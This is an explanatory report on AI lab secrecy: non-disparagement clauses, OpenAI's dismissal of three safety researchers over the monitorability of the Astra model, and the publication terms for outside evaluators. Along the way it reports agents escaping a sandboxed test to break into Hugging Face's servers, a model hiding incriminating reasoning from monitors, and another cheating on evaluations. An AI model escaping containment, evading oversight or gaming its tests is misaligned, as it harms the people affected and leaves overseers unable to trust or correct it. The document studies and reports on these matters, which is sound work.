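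On the same day, the BBC published an interview with Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had just left DeepMind after three years. She objected to Google's growing work with the American and Israeli militaries. She spoke even though, she said, her contract in principle barred her from criticising Google for life. She told the BBC that colleagues feared retaliation and damage to their careers. Google replied that it had dedicated channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation, as Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* reported.

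The two spoke partly about how reliable the technology is and who controls it. Google had signed an agreement earlier in 2026 that allowed the Pentagon to use its models on classified systems. Kirsch considered current models "not robust enough" for such work. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* quotes him as saying that Google seemed to have no right to veto particular uses and little visibility into them. The agreement does restrict domestic mass surveillance, and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. People inside the company are well placed to ask whether Google can check that the Pentagon respects these limits, but a clause that forbids all criticism would keep them from asking in public.

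Liguori's interview prompted current staff to check their own contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984", after George Orwell's novel. The Washington Post reported the protest on 3 November, after reviewing one contract and speaking to two employees. One of them argued that the public deserved to know about AI's harms and that "often this is the only way that people find out" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*).

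Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026) defends the staff but cautions that criticising an employer doesn't make someone impartial. An employee may misjudge a risk, lack part of the context or dislike a lawful business decision. These are good reasons to check critics' claims against other evidence, but weak reasons for a lifelong ban on criticism, which also silences critics who are right.

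On 30 October, before the Post's report, a Google executive had told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. A spokesperson then said that Google had recently updated its terms for new hires, "removing the post-termination aspect of non-disparagement clauses". The update did not change existing contracts. The protesting employees wanted Google to amend those, but in early November it had still not said whether it would.

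British law voids such a clause to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure, and one employee doubted that Google could enforce the ban at all. "If it's not enforceable then the reason is to basically intimidate people," the employee told the Post. Nobody has published evidence of that motive, and the clause may have been standard wording that no one at Google reconsidered. But whatever Google intended, employees who are unsure whether a court would side with them will often stay quiet.

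### The two contracts compared

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| When people signed | On leaving | Often as a condition of employment |
| What they risked | Vested equity, the right to sell it, and unlimited damages | Legal action for breach of contract; no reported threat to equity |
| How long the ban lasted | For life | For life |
| Whether they could discuss it | No | Staff discussed it internally, and Kirsch published his clause |
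| How the company retreated | It released most former staff and removed the clause from its exit papers | It promised not to enforce the clause against leavers and removed the lifelong part for new hires |

OpenAI's contract was much more coercive than DeepMind's because OpenAI asked people to sign as they left, when it could threaten several years of their pay. A DeepMind recruit who noticed the clause could turn the job down and lose nothing already earned. But DeepMind's contract was easier to sign without thinking. Recruits had not yet seen anything to criticise and may hardly have noticed the clause, as the surprise in October suggests, whereas people leaving OpenAI knew much better what they might want to say.

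OpenAI retreated faster and further than Google. Within a week of Piper's first report, it released people who had already signed. Google changed the terms only for future employees and left everyone else with an assurance, which later management could withdraw. Spider's Web makes the same distinction between promising not to apply a term and deleting it from a signed contract.

Both changes loosened restrictions on what people may say after they leave. New hires at Google still may not disparage the company while they work there. The two employees who spoke to the Post asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation from Google.

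## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

The non-disparagement clauses at OpenAI and DeepMind restricted what people could say after they left. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, over how they had handled sensitive information while they worked there. The researchers say OpenAI was punishing them for raising safety concerns or for working with outsiders, which OpenAI denies. The dispute grew out of a design choice about how much of its reasoning a model should write in words people can read.

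### Performance and readable reasoning

A transformer, the usual design for large language models, has a stack of layers, each of which does a calculation on the output of the one below. When the top layer has produced a token, which is a word or part of one, the model adds it to the text and starts again at the bottom. A calculation with more steps than the stack has layers won't fit into one pass, so the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The model therefore uses its chain of thought, which overseers can check for misbehaviour, as working memory.

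In a looped transformer, a design also known as recurrent depth, the model runs part of the stack several times before it writes the next token. If the stack has L layers and the model runs a block of b layers r times, the number of steps it can take between one written token and the next is:

d = L + b(r − 1)

Suppose that an invented model has 60 layers and loops a block of 20, and that a problem needs 6,000 steps in sequence, one per layer. The more often the model runs the block, the less it has to write:

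| Passes through the block | Steps per token | Fewest tokens the model must write |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 100 |
| 4 | 120 | 50 |
| 10 | 240 | 25 |
| 28 | 600 | 10 |

With 28 passes, an overseer has a tenth as many words to read, and ten times as much happens between words.

Companies have good commercial reasons to use looped transformers, which hide part of a model's reasoning. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …* (Kahn, 2026) cites studies finding that looped transformers can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Hiding part of the reasoning also makes it harder to distil a model, or train a cheaper one on its output. American AI companies have accused Chinese competitors of distilling their models.

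Looping alone doesn't remove the chain of thought. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, points out that looping adds hidden calculation before each token, as ordinary layers do, and that a larger model would have the same effect. The loss of readable reasoning is therefore a matter of degree, and outsiders can't tell how much has been lost unless the developer publishes the number of layers and passes.

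### What the 2025 paper asked developers to preserve

In July 2025, 41 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other organisations published a joint position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). They argued that readable reasoning gave developers a rare chance to catch misbehaviour, and that developers could easily lose that chance. At the time, Korbak worked at the British government's AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. Their co-authors included Wang, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

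They described several ways developers could lose it. If engineers reward a model only for correct answers, its reasoning may drift away from legible English as training continues. If they reward the reasoning itself for looking good, the model may learn to write reasoning that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. Rewarding pleasing final answers can have a similar but weaker effect, because the same parts of the model often produce the reasoning and the answer. A model with a new architecture (the arrangement of its layers and connections) might not need to put its thoughts into words at all.

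Korbak and colleagues asked developers to test monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. They suggested that developers weigh whether to go ahead with a design that lacks readable reasoning, and explain the decision in the system card if they release the model. If monitorability fell during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version. They thought a small loss of monitorability could be acceptable if training on the reasoning made a model much better behaved. They also warned that a chain of thought can look harmless while harmful reasoning happens elsewhere in the model, so they recommended monitoring only as an addition to other safety measures.

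Korbak and Balesni then joined OpenAI, where the subject was open to discussion. In November 2025 the research organisation FAR.AI published Korbak's talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (2025), in which he listed a shift towards hidden reasoning among the threats to monitorability. The next month OpenAI published its own tests in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025).

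### What OpenAI disclosed about Astra

OpenAI did much of what the paper had asked when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In the system card, which The Stack quotes, it reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought" monitorability compared with earlier models. In its safety overview, OpenAI added that Astra had more control than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, over what it wrote in its chain of thought, and was less likely to include anything incriminating.

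OpenAI said the worrying results came largely from tests in which staff told the model to evade monitoring, and it found no sign that Astra hid messages inside ordinary text. In its other tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. But OpenAI said it took the trend seriously and needed ways of auditing a model that don't depend on its chain of thought.

Lower monitorability also makes other good results harder to interpret, such as the halving of flags for misbehaviour in simulated coding work. Suppose that Sol misbehaved 100 times and a monitor caught 90 cases, while Astra misbehaved 75 times and the monitor caught only 45. Flags would halve, but misbehaviour would fall by only a quarter. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's flags may depend less on the chain of thought than this example assumes.

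The overview does not explain why monitorability fell, and it doesn't mention the model's architecture.

### From the proposals to the dismissals

The fullest account of what happened inside OpenAI is an October Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In summer 2026, employees of several AI companies were discussing efforts to develop more opaque models, which could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Greenblatt drafted a proposal for companies to avoid developing such models. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included Pachocki.

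By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal for companies to agree not to pursue designs that kept people from seeing a model's written reasoning. This went further than the 2025 paper, which called for developers to weigh the loss and explain their choice. Balesni said he discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He also said he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt about it.

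Meanwhile OpenAI was investigating a serious incident. In July, hundreds of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped an isolated cybersecurity test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI agreed to let METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models, examine what the agents had done. According to the article in Hindustan Times, people inside OpenAI disagreed about METR's access. OpenAI said Mia Glaese, its vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak said he warned colleagues that METR wouldn't get enough access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and made Korbak its main technical contact for it. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the records.

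METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026, sets out the terms of the inquiry. OpenAI chose the dates and questions to be covered, and excluded its own investigation and planned remedies. METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. METR took no payment, but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the records.

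OpenAI had planned for METR's team to spend two days on its premises with about 285 transcripts of agents' work. After METR asked how OpenAI had assembled the data and pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice. The three investigators spent six days there in total and worked with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning. METR wrote that the broader data had greatly strengthened the report. Korbak's worry about access was therefore reasonable at the start, and OpenAI addressed at least part of it.

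OpenAI was stricter about what METR could publish. METR's private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public report, to protect its intellectual property. METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the unreleased model behind most of the attack. METR said that, except where the report noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions. METR also admitted that it had considered whether a critical report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this had affected its judgement calls during drafting and editing, but it stood by its findings.

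On 1 September The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if this was true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Others worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in 2024 without signing its non-disparagement agreement, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and asked him to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

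Pachocki answered the next day that he wanted to prevent a "race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting" (TNW, 2026). According to Kahn, he and several colleagues said that OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder anyway, for reasons unrelated to architecture, and promised more details of Astra's design.

Within weeks an OpenAI official announced an internal investigation into the leak. The security team called in Korbak, Balesni and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. On some of the phones, the investigators found that the owner had set encrypted Signal chats with an outside safety researcher to disappear. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. About a week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate 2 p.m. meetings and fired them.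 The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October, as Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*.

### What each side says

All three researchers deny ever sharing OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. In an open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, published on 8 October, they wrote that they were not The Information's source and had not exceeded their mandate in talking to outsiders. They had coordinated those conversations with board members and top executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They also wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press (2026).

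Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but didn't tell him what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI actually fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing its ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He called the firings "pretextual".

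OpenAI gave Wang a different reason. She said the company fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had once needed access to the inbox for her work, and said she had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove her access, without success. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake. She says she reported this immediately and did not share the contents. An OpenAI spokeswoman then told the Wall Street Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. If so, OpenAI hasn't said publicly what Wang did wrong, though it may object to what it thinks she did with the message.

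Greenblatt denied being the source of the leak. He told the Journal that he takes confidentiality "very seriously" and never gives secrets to reporters. METR has since hired him.

OpenAI's leaders have consistently said that the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they wrote that the investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, that it forgives good-faith mistakes, and that staff argue about safety every day. They thought a public exchange over the details would resolve nothing. OpenAI also told NPR that each of the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work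 with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI had not approved Signal for such conversations, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

Neither OpenAI nor Korbak disputes that his job included talking to METR, or that he and Greenblatt used Signal as well as the company's Slack. A company can authorise an employee to speak with an outsider and still forbid them to do it where it keeps no record. Korbak replied that people in Silicon Valley regard disappearing messages as a basic security practice. That is a fair defence of his intentions, but the messages are gone, so OpenAI can't check what they contained and the researchers can't produce them to show that they were harmless.

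### The evidence for retaliation

The timing fits both explanations. OpenAI fired three critics within about a month of an embarrassing article on the subject they had been raising. But Korbak had discussed that subject in public since at least November 2025 without losing his job. OpenAI acted only after somebody leaked the design, so the leak probably prompted the investigation. It is harder to tell whether the investigators found a real breach or used a minor one to get rid of people who had become inconvenient.

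It also seems suspicious that all three were prominent advocates of safety, but an honest investigation into contacts with outside safety organisations would also have fallen mainly on critics, because the people most likely to talk with METR or Redwood are those who worry about safety. In a hypothetical company of 1,000 people, 100 of them critics, the chance that three people picked at random are all critics is about 0.1%. If only ten employees have such contacts and nine of them are critics, the chance that three picked at random from those ten are all critics is 70%.

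Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who argues that people should hold AI companies to account, thinks the reasons were probably pretexts, because they were weak and differed from person to person even though OpenAI held all three meetings at the same time. The simultaneous meetings are weak evidence, because an employer that suspected three people of working together would want to keep them from warning one another. Different people can also break different rules. The shifting explanation for Wang's dismissal is better evidence for his view, because OpenAI has disowned the only reason she says it gave her.

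OpenAI has not published the investigation's findings or said what information the three mishandled. Describing a leaked secret in public would spread it further, but that doesn't explain why the researchers received nothing in writing. If they shared a secret, OpenAI could tell them which one without revealing it to anyone new.

Several kinds of evidence could settle the matter:

- The rules that OpenAI had given staff about outside evaluators and messaging apps before September, and the exact permission it gave Balesni. A clear written ban on Signal would support the company, while a vague rule that many people ignored would support the researchers.
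- The treatment of other employees. The security team also questioned people other than these three. If some had used Signal in the same way and kept their jobs, OpenAI would need to explain the difference.
- The date on which managers first discussed removing any of the three. A discussion before The Information's article would suggest that the leak was an excuse.
- Surviving messages, or records on the recipients' side, that show whether any secret left the company.

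An independent reviewer could examine all of this in confidence and publish only a conclusion. Without such a review, it is reasonable to suspect retaliation, but the suspicion remains unconfirmed. The motives may also have been mixed, because a company can enforce a genuine rule more harshly against people who annoy its leaders.

OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024. That April, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on its team for controlling very capable AI, for "allegedly leaking information". Aschenbrenner disputed this in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June. He said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after checking it for sensitive details. OpenAI denied that his dismissal was related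 to the concerns he had raised.

Like Aschenbrenner, Balesni says that he removed the secrets from a document about safety and sent it to outsiders for a legitimate purpose. Aschenbrenner relied on what he described as normal practice, whereas Balesni says that OpenAI had expressly authorised his conversations with Greenblatt. The two cases show that OpenAI's safety researchers and managers have disagreed for years about what counts as a secret. A researcher who removes the details they consider sensitive may leave in others that the company wants to protect. The cases don't establish that OpenAI uses leaks as a pretext for dismissals.

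### A tradeoff that is also a trade secret

This disagreement is especially hard to avoid when it concerns architecture. To judge whether OpenAI gave up too much readable reasoning for performance, an outsider would want to know which layers Astra loops, how often, and how much computing this saves, which are also details a competitor would want. OpenAI could more easily explain the 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users, because the explanation was a badly chosen reward that few competitors would want to copy.

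Secrecy also made the public argument worse. Raschka could only infer what The Information's report meant, and he suspected its journalist might have misunderstood the method. Pachocki called the reporting confused but couldn't fully correct it without giving details OpenAI wasn't ready to publish. His fear of a race was sensible, since competitors who believe OpenAI has abandoned readable reasoning may feel free to do so too. More disclosure would have reduced that risk, but it would also have taught competitors how to build the design.

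On 10 September, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggested a way round the problem. Companies would report opaque serial depth, which is roughly the longest chain of steps a model can take without writing anything readable (d in the formula above). They could express it as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth. In the invented example, a company would report that its model was twice as deep as an ordinary one with 60 layers, without saying whether it had looped 20 layers four times or built 120. Outsiders could verify the number without seeing the design by interviewing employees, who could also report problems to them in confidence.

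Redwood Research concedes that reporting the depth would still mean "sharing some intellectual property". Competitors could infer from a sudden jump in depth that a company had found something worth copying. The number also measures only the length of the reasoning a model could hide, not how much it does hide. The proposal therefore adds tests in which experts try to make a model reason without revealing it, and a published policy on how the company trades performance against monitorability. Still, reporting the depth would have given the public more information about Astra's design than the safety overview did, while revealing much less than a description of the layers.

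### Official and informal channels

OpenAI's official disclosures were slow and incomplete but reliable. The company stood behind the Astra results, and METR could tell readers the terms it had worked under. People also shared information informally, through Slack links, Signal chats and drafts passed between friends. This was faster and let people in different companies work on a common position before anyone had to defend it in public. But it left no shared record of who had permission to say what, so when a secret leaked, everyone who had shared information this way became a suspect.

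The official channel also depends on the informal one. METR's investigators learned about problems in their data partly by talking with nine OpenAI researchers, whom they described as forthcoming. Employees who are afraid to volunteer information can comply with every written term of an inquiry and still leave investigators unaware of what to ask for. Korbak said that former colleagues had told him they were "afraid to talk to third parties now" and afraid to raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he has a grievance, but dismissals without a published explanation are likely to have that effect whatever OpenAI intended, because staff who can't tell which contact broke the rules will also avoid permitted ones.

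U.S. Representative Greg Casar of Texas wrote of the dismissals, "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers," and promised to send OpenAI a demand for transparency, according to Common Dreams.

The three researchers' letter urged OpenAI not to use the firings as an excuse to end its work with outside evaluators. OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with several, and agreed that an industry-wide commitment to monitorability was needed. Later in October it announced that it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. So far, OpenAI has not ended its work with outside evaluators. Korbak has asked companies for clear rules on how staff may talk with auditors. Such rules would protect secrets as well as employees, because researchers who knew exactly which details and which apps were off limits would have less excuse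 for a breach, and the company would find it harder to accuse them falsely.

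## What outside evaluators may publish

Once the public can use a model, an outside evaluator can test it without asking the developer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two such evaluations from early 2025, of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, and marks both "no company involvement". An evaluator working this way can publish whatever it finds. But with a closed model such as GPT-5, the evaluator would have to start after the release and would see little more than a paying customer does.

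An evaluator who wants access to unreleased versions of a model, its unedited reasoning or the developer's staff has to promise confidentiality and let the developer read its report before publication. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) received the model's raw chain of thought and OpenAI's answers to questions about risk. METR saw some fairly open misbehaviour, and warned that if later models seemed to misbehave less, they might only have learnt to avoid detection. It thought nobody could rule this out without "deep access to internal systems".

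### What the contracts require

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of the company's contracts with evaluators who test its models before release. Evaluators must submit anything they want to publish and wait for written approval. The contracts treat an unreleased model's answers, the evaluator's own work, and the contract terms as confidential. OpenAI helped readers by publishing the excerpts, since evaluators bound by these contracts could not freely disclose the terms themselves.

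Under one excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years for anything that isn't a trade secret, and researchers may publish results they obtained from a version that OpenAI has released. They would still need approval to publish results from an earlier version that OpenAI never released.

OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Accuracy is the looser standard. A company can correct a wrong date without affecting the findings, but it may also treat an interpretation it dislikes as an error.

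OpenAI lists METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 among the works published after such a review. METR disclosed the review in the report's "note on independence". Lucas Sato of METR wrote in a LessWrong comment that the published version left out details and wording of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI. He said that none of these omissions affected METR's conclusions or tone.

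The checklist was a set of questions to OpenAI about the model. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Readers of the GPT-5 report therefore had to trust a conclusion that relied partly on statements they couldn't read in full. In its November 2025 report on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR printed a summary of the assurances, including one that OpenAI had put no direct pressure on the model in training to hide misaligned reasoning. METR added that it had not verified the statements and was assuming they were true. A reader who doubts one of these assurances can work out which of METR's conclusions to doubt.

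METR's notes on the Codex-Max and Sol reports state that OpenAI's communications and legal teams "required review and approval". METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check for secrets and would not judge its conclusions about safety, and it says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But it told readers that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and told them not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

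The understanding seems to have held for Sol. METR reported catching the model cheating on its tests more often than any public model it had run on the same setup. It estimated that Sol could complete tasks of about 11 hours half the time if cheating counted as failure, and tasks of more than 270 hours if it counted as success. OpenAI approved publication of these awkward results. It's harder to predict how a company would treat a finding that gave it reason to cancel a launch, which is when the legal right would matter most.

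### Dependence on the developer

METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though it uses free access and computing credit from the companies. OpenAI says it offers to pay all its evaluators and never makes payment depend on the result. These policies reduce the financial pressure, and METR has other funding. Its *Updates* reports about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026. But METR still needs companies to invite it back, because donors can't give it access to unreleased models. In its report on the Hugging Face attack, METR acknowledged that it had been thinking about this.

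The developer also controls the timetable. METR received an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November, which OpenAI confirmed as final on 11 November. On 12 November, OpenAI said that a bug might have affected METR's results and that METR should ideally rerun the tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. A rushed evaluator has less time to follow up anything strange, though nothing suggests that OpenAI caused the delay on purpose.

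### Evaluators inside the companies

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began to let embedded evaluators work inside their companies, with access to internal systems and staff. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher at OpenAI to test its system for monitoring its models. According to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the two could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had them accompanied on site, and the devices it issued them stayed there.

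OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary and to let OpenAI redact sensitive information. They could not independently disclose what it redacted. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, they said the pilot was not meant to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public. They expected later evaluations to be more open.

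Those terms predate the companies' public promises. In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI laboratories, and Anthropic pledged to give them employee-level access. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI on 12 September.

Reuters reported in October that both companies had privately sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. On 14 October METR proposed its own terms, including private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

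Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessors have. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank regulators' practice of stationing permanent examiners in the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look somewhat better than it is, because Anthropic chose METR, while banks don't choose their examiners.

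METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in this tier by reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge.

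OpenAI announced its own agreements on 16 November, with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and plans a second assessment, of the company's monitoring.
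- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training.
- Goodfire, which studies the calculations inside models, will help find and fix problems during training.

Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire refused because it thought it could do more good by not selling. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but OpenAI will learn more from Goodfire's work than the public will.

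The table compares the terms. A dash marks a term that press reports of the agreement leave out.

| Arrangement | Access | Duration | Who may redact | Whether evaluators may disclose redactions | What is excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's report on GPT-5, August 2025 | The model before release, its reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to a checklist | One evaluation before release | OpenAI, through its review before publication | METR's Sato listed them afterwards | From the report: checklist details, longer reasoning extracts, and context on an interim report |
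| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | 21 July to 11 August | OpenAI | Not independently | From publication: everything beyond a broad summary |
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | – | Anthropic, in narrow categories | Yes, and METR may dispute them | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture |
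| Apollo at OpenAI, November 2026 | Selected models, code, training data and approved staff | Four months | OpenAI, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions | Anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods; internal Slack |
| Goodfire, METR and Transluce at OpenAI, November 2026 | Goodfire: model internals. METR: versions and records from one large training run. Transluce: alignment tests | – | OpenAI | – | Internal Slack |

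### Knowing what is missing

Apollo will publish two reports, with its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it could not assess. If OpenAI redacts evidence, Apollo may explain how this affects its conclusions and how well readers can judge them. This right lets an evaluator be open about the limits of its own openness, which is called meta-transparency. Readers can then judge how much to trust the rest of the report without the evaluator revealing any secrets.

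Apollo plans to test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that demanding tests don't bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would give it away. Suppose that a reader thinks each claim has a 10% chance of hiding a serious flaw, independently of the others, and that Apollo would find such a flaw 80% of the time if it could investigate properly. When it investigates a claim and finds nothing, the chance of a flaw there falls to:

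(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) = 2.2%

If Apollo can't investigate a claim, the chance stays at 10%. The chance that at least one of the four hides a flaw then depends on how many Apollo could investigate:

| Claims investigated, with no flaw found | Chance of at least one flaw |
|---|---|
| 4 | 8% |
| 3 | 16% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 1 | 29% |
| 0 | 34% |

If Apollo reported only that it found no serious flaws, its report would read the same in every row. A reader who assumed that Apollo had investigated everything would put the chance at 8%, but if Apollo couldn't assess two of the claims, the chance would be 22%. Apollo can prevent this mistake by naming the claims it couldn't assess.

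Conversations with staff follow a stricter rule. Apollo can publish information from them only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. A refusal doesn't prove that OpenAI is hiding a danger, because the employee may have been wrong or the statement may have contained a trade secret. But readers may suspect a danger, which gives OpenAI a reason to confirm anything harmless. If Apollo had to keep refusals secret, OpenAI could decline as often as it liked without readers knowing.

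In the summer pilot, the evaluators could tell the public that OpenAI had a right to redact, but not where it had done so. A reader of their summary can't tell whether a topic is missing because OpenAI removed it, the work didn't cover it, or there was nothing to report. METR has more freedom at Anthropic, where it can say that a particular redaction was unjustified.

An evaluator who has seen a report's full text can also vouch for the redacted version. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic made this possible by giving METR both versions of its report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage.

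Meta-transparency covers only the gaps the evaluator knows about. If nobody tells Apollo about a training experiment, it can't list that experiment among the things it was unable to examine. Its reports will therefore depend on whom it can talk to as well as what it may publish.

### The fear of leaks

According to The Straits Times, AI companies worry that evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to competitors. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and even a careful researcher could reveal confidential information by asking one company a question that occurred to them at the other. Company laptops and escorts make it harder to copy files, but researchers still remember what they have read.

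Evaluators are also targets for thieves, who might find several companies' secrets in one evaluator's files. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Anthropic withholds model architecture from METR because it considers this information especially likely to leak, according to Hindustan Times. But the dispute over OpenAI's Astra was about architecture. Even under the most open of these agreements, METR would struggle to check whether a new design had made Anthropic's models harder to monitor. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that such information, which is valuable and relevant to risk, leads to disputes and redactions.

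A legislature or regulator might accept this exclusion more readily if the company reported a substitute, such as the depth of hidden calculation, a measure Redwood proposed in September.

### Altman's pledge and the November terms

In September Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI now gives them "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, cites Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, as saying that the evaluators' access was very narrow. She said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack, where employees can see what colleagues are discussing.

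Apollo may talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. An employee with a safety concern would therefore have to let the company know they were raising it, and few are likely to do so a few weeks after OpenAI fired three safety researchers. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can suggest people for approval, and that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

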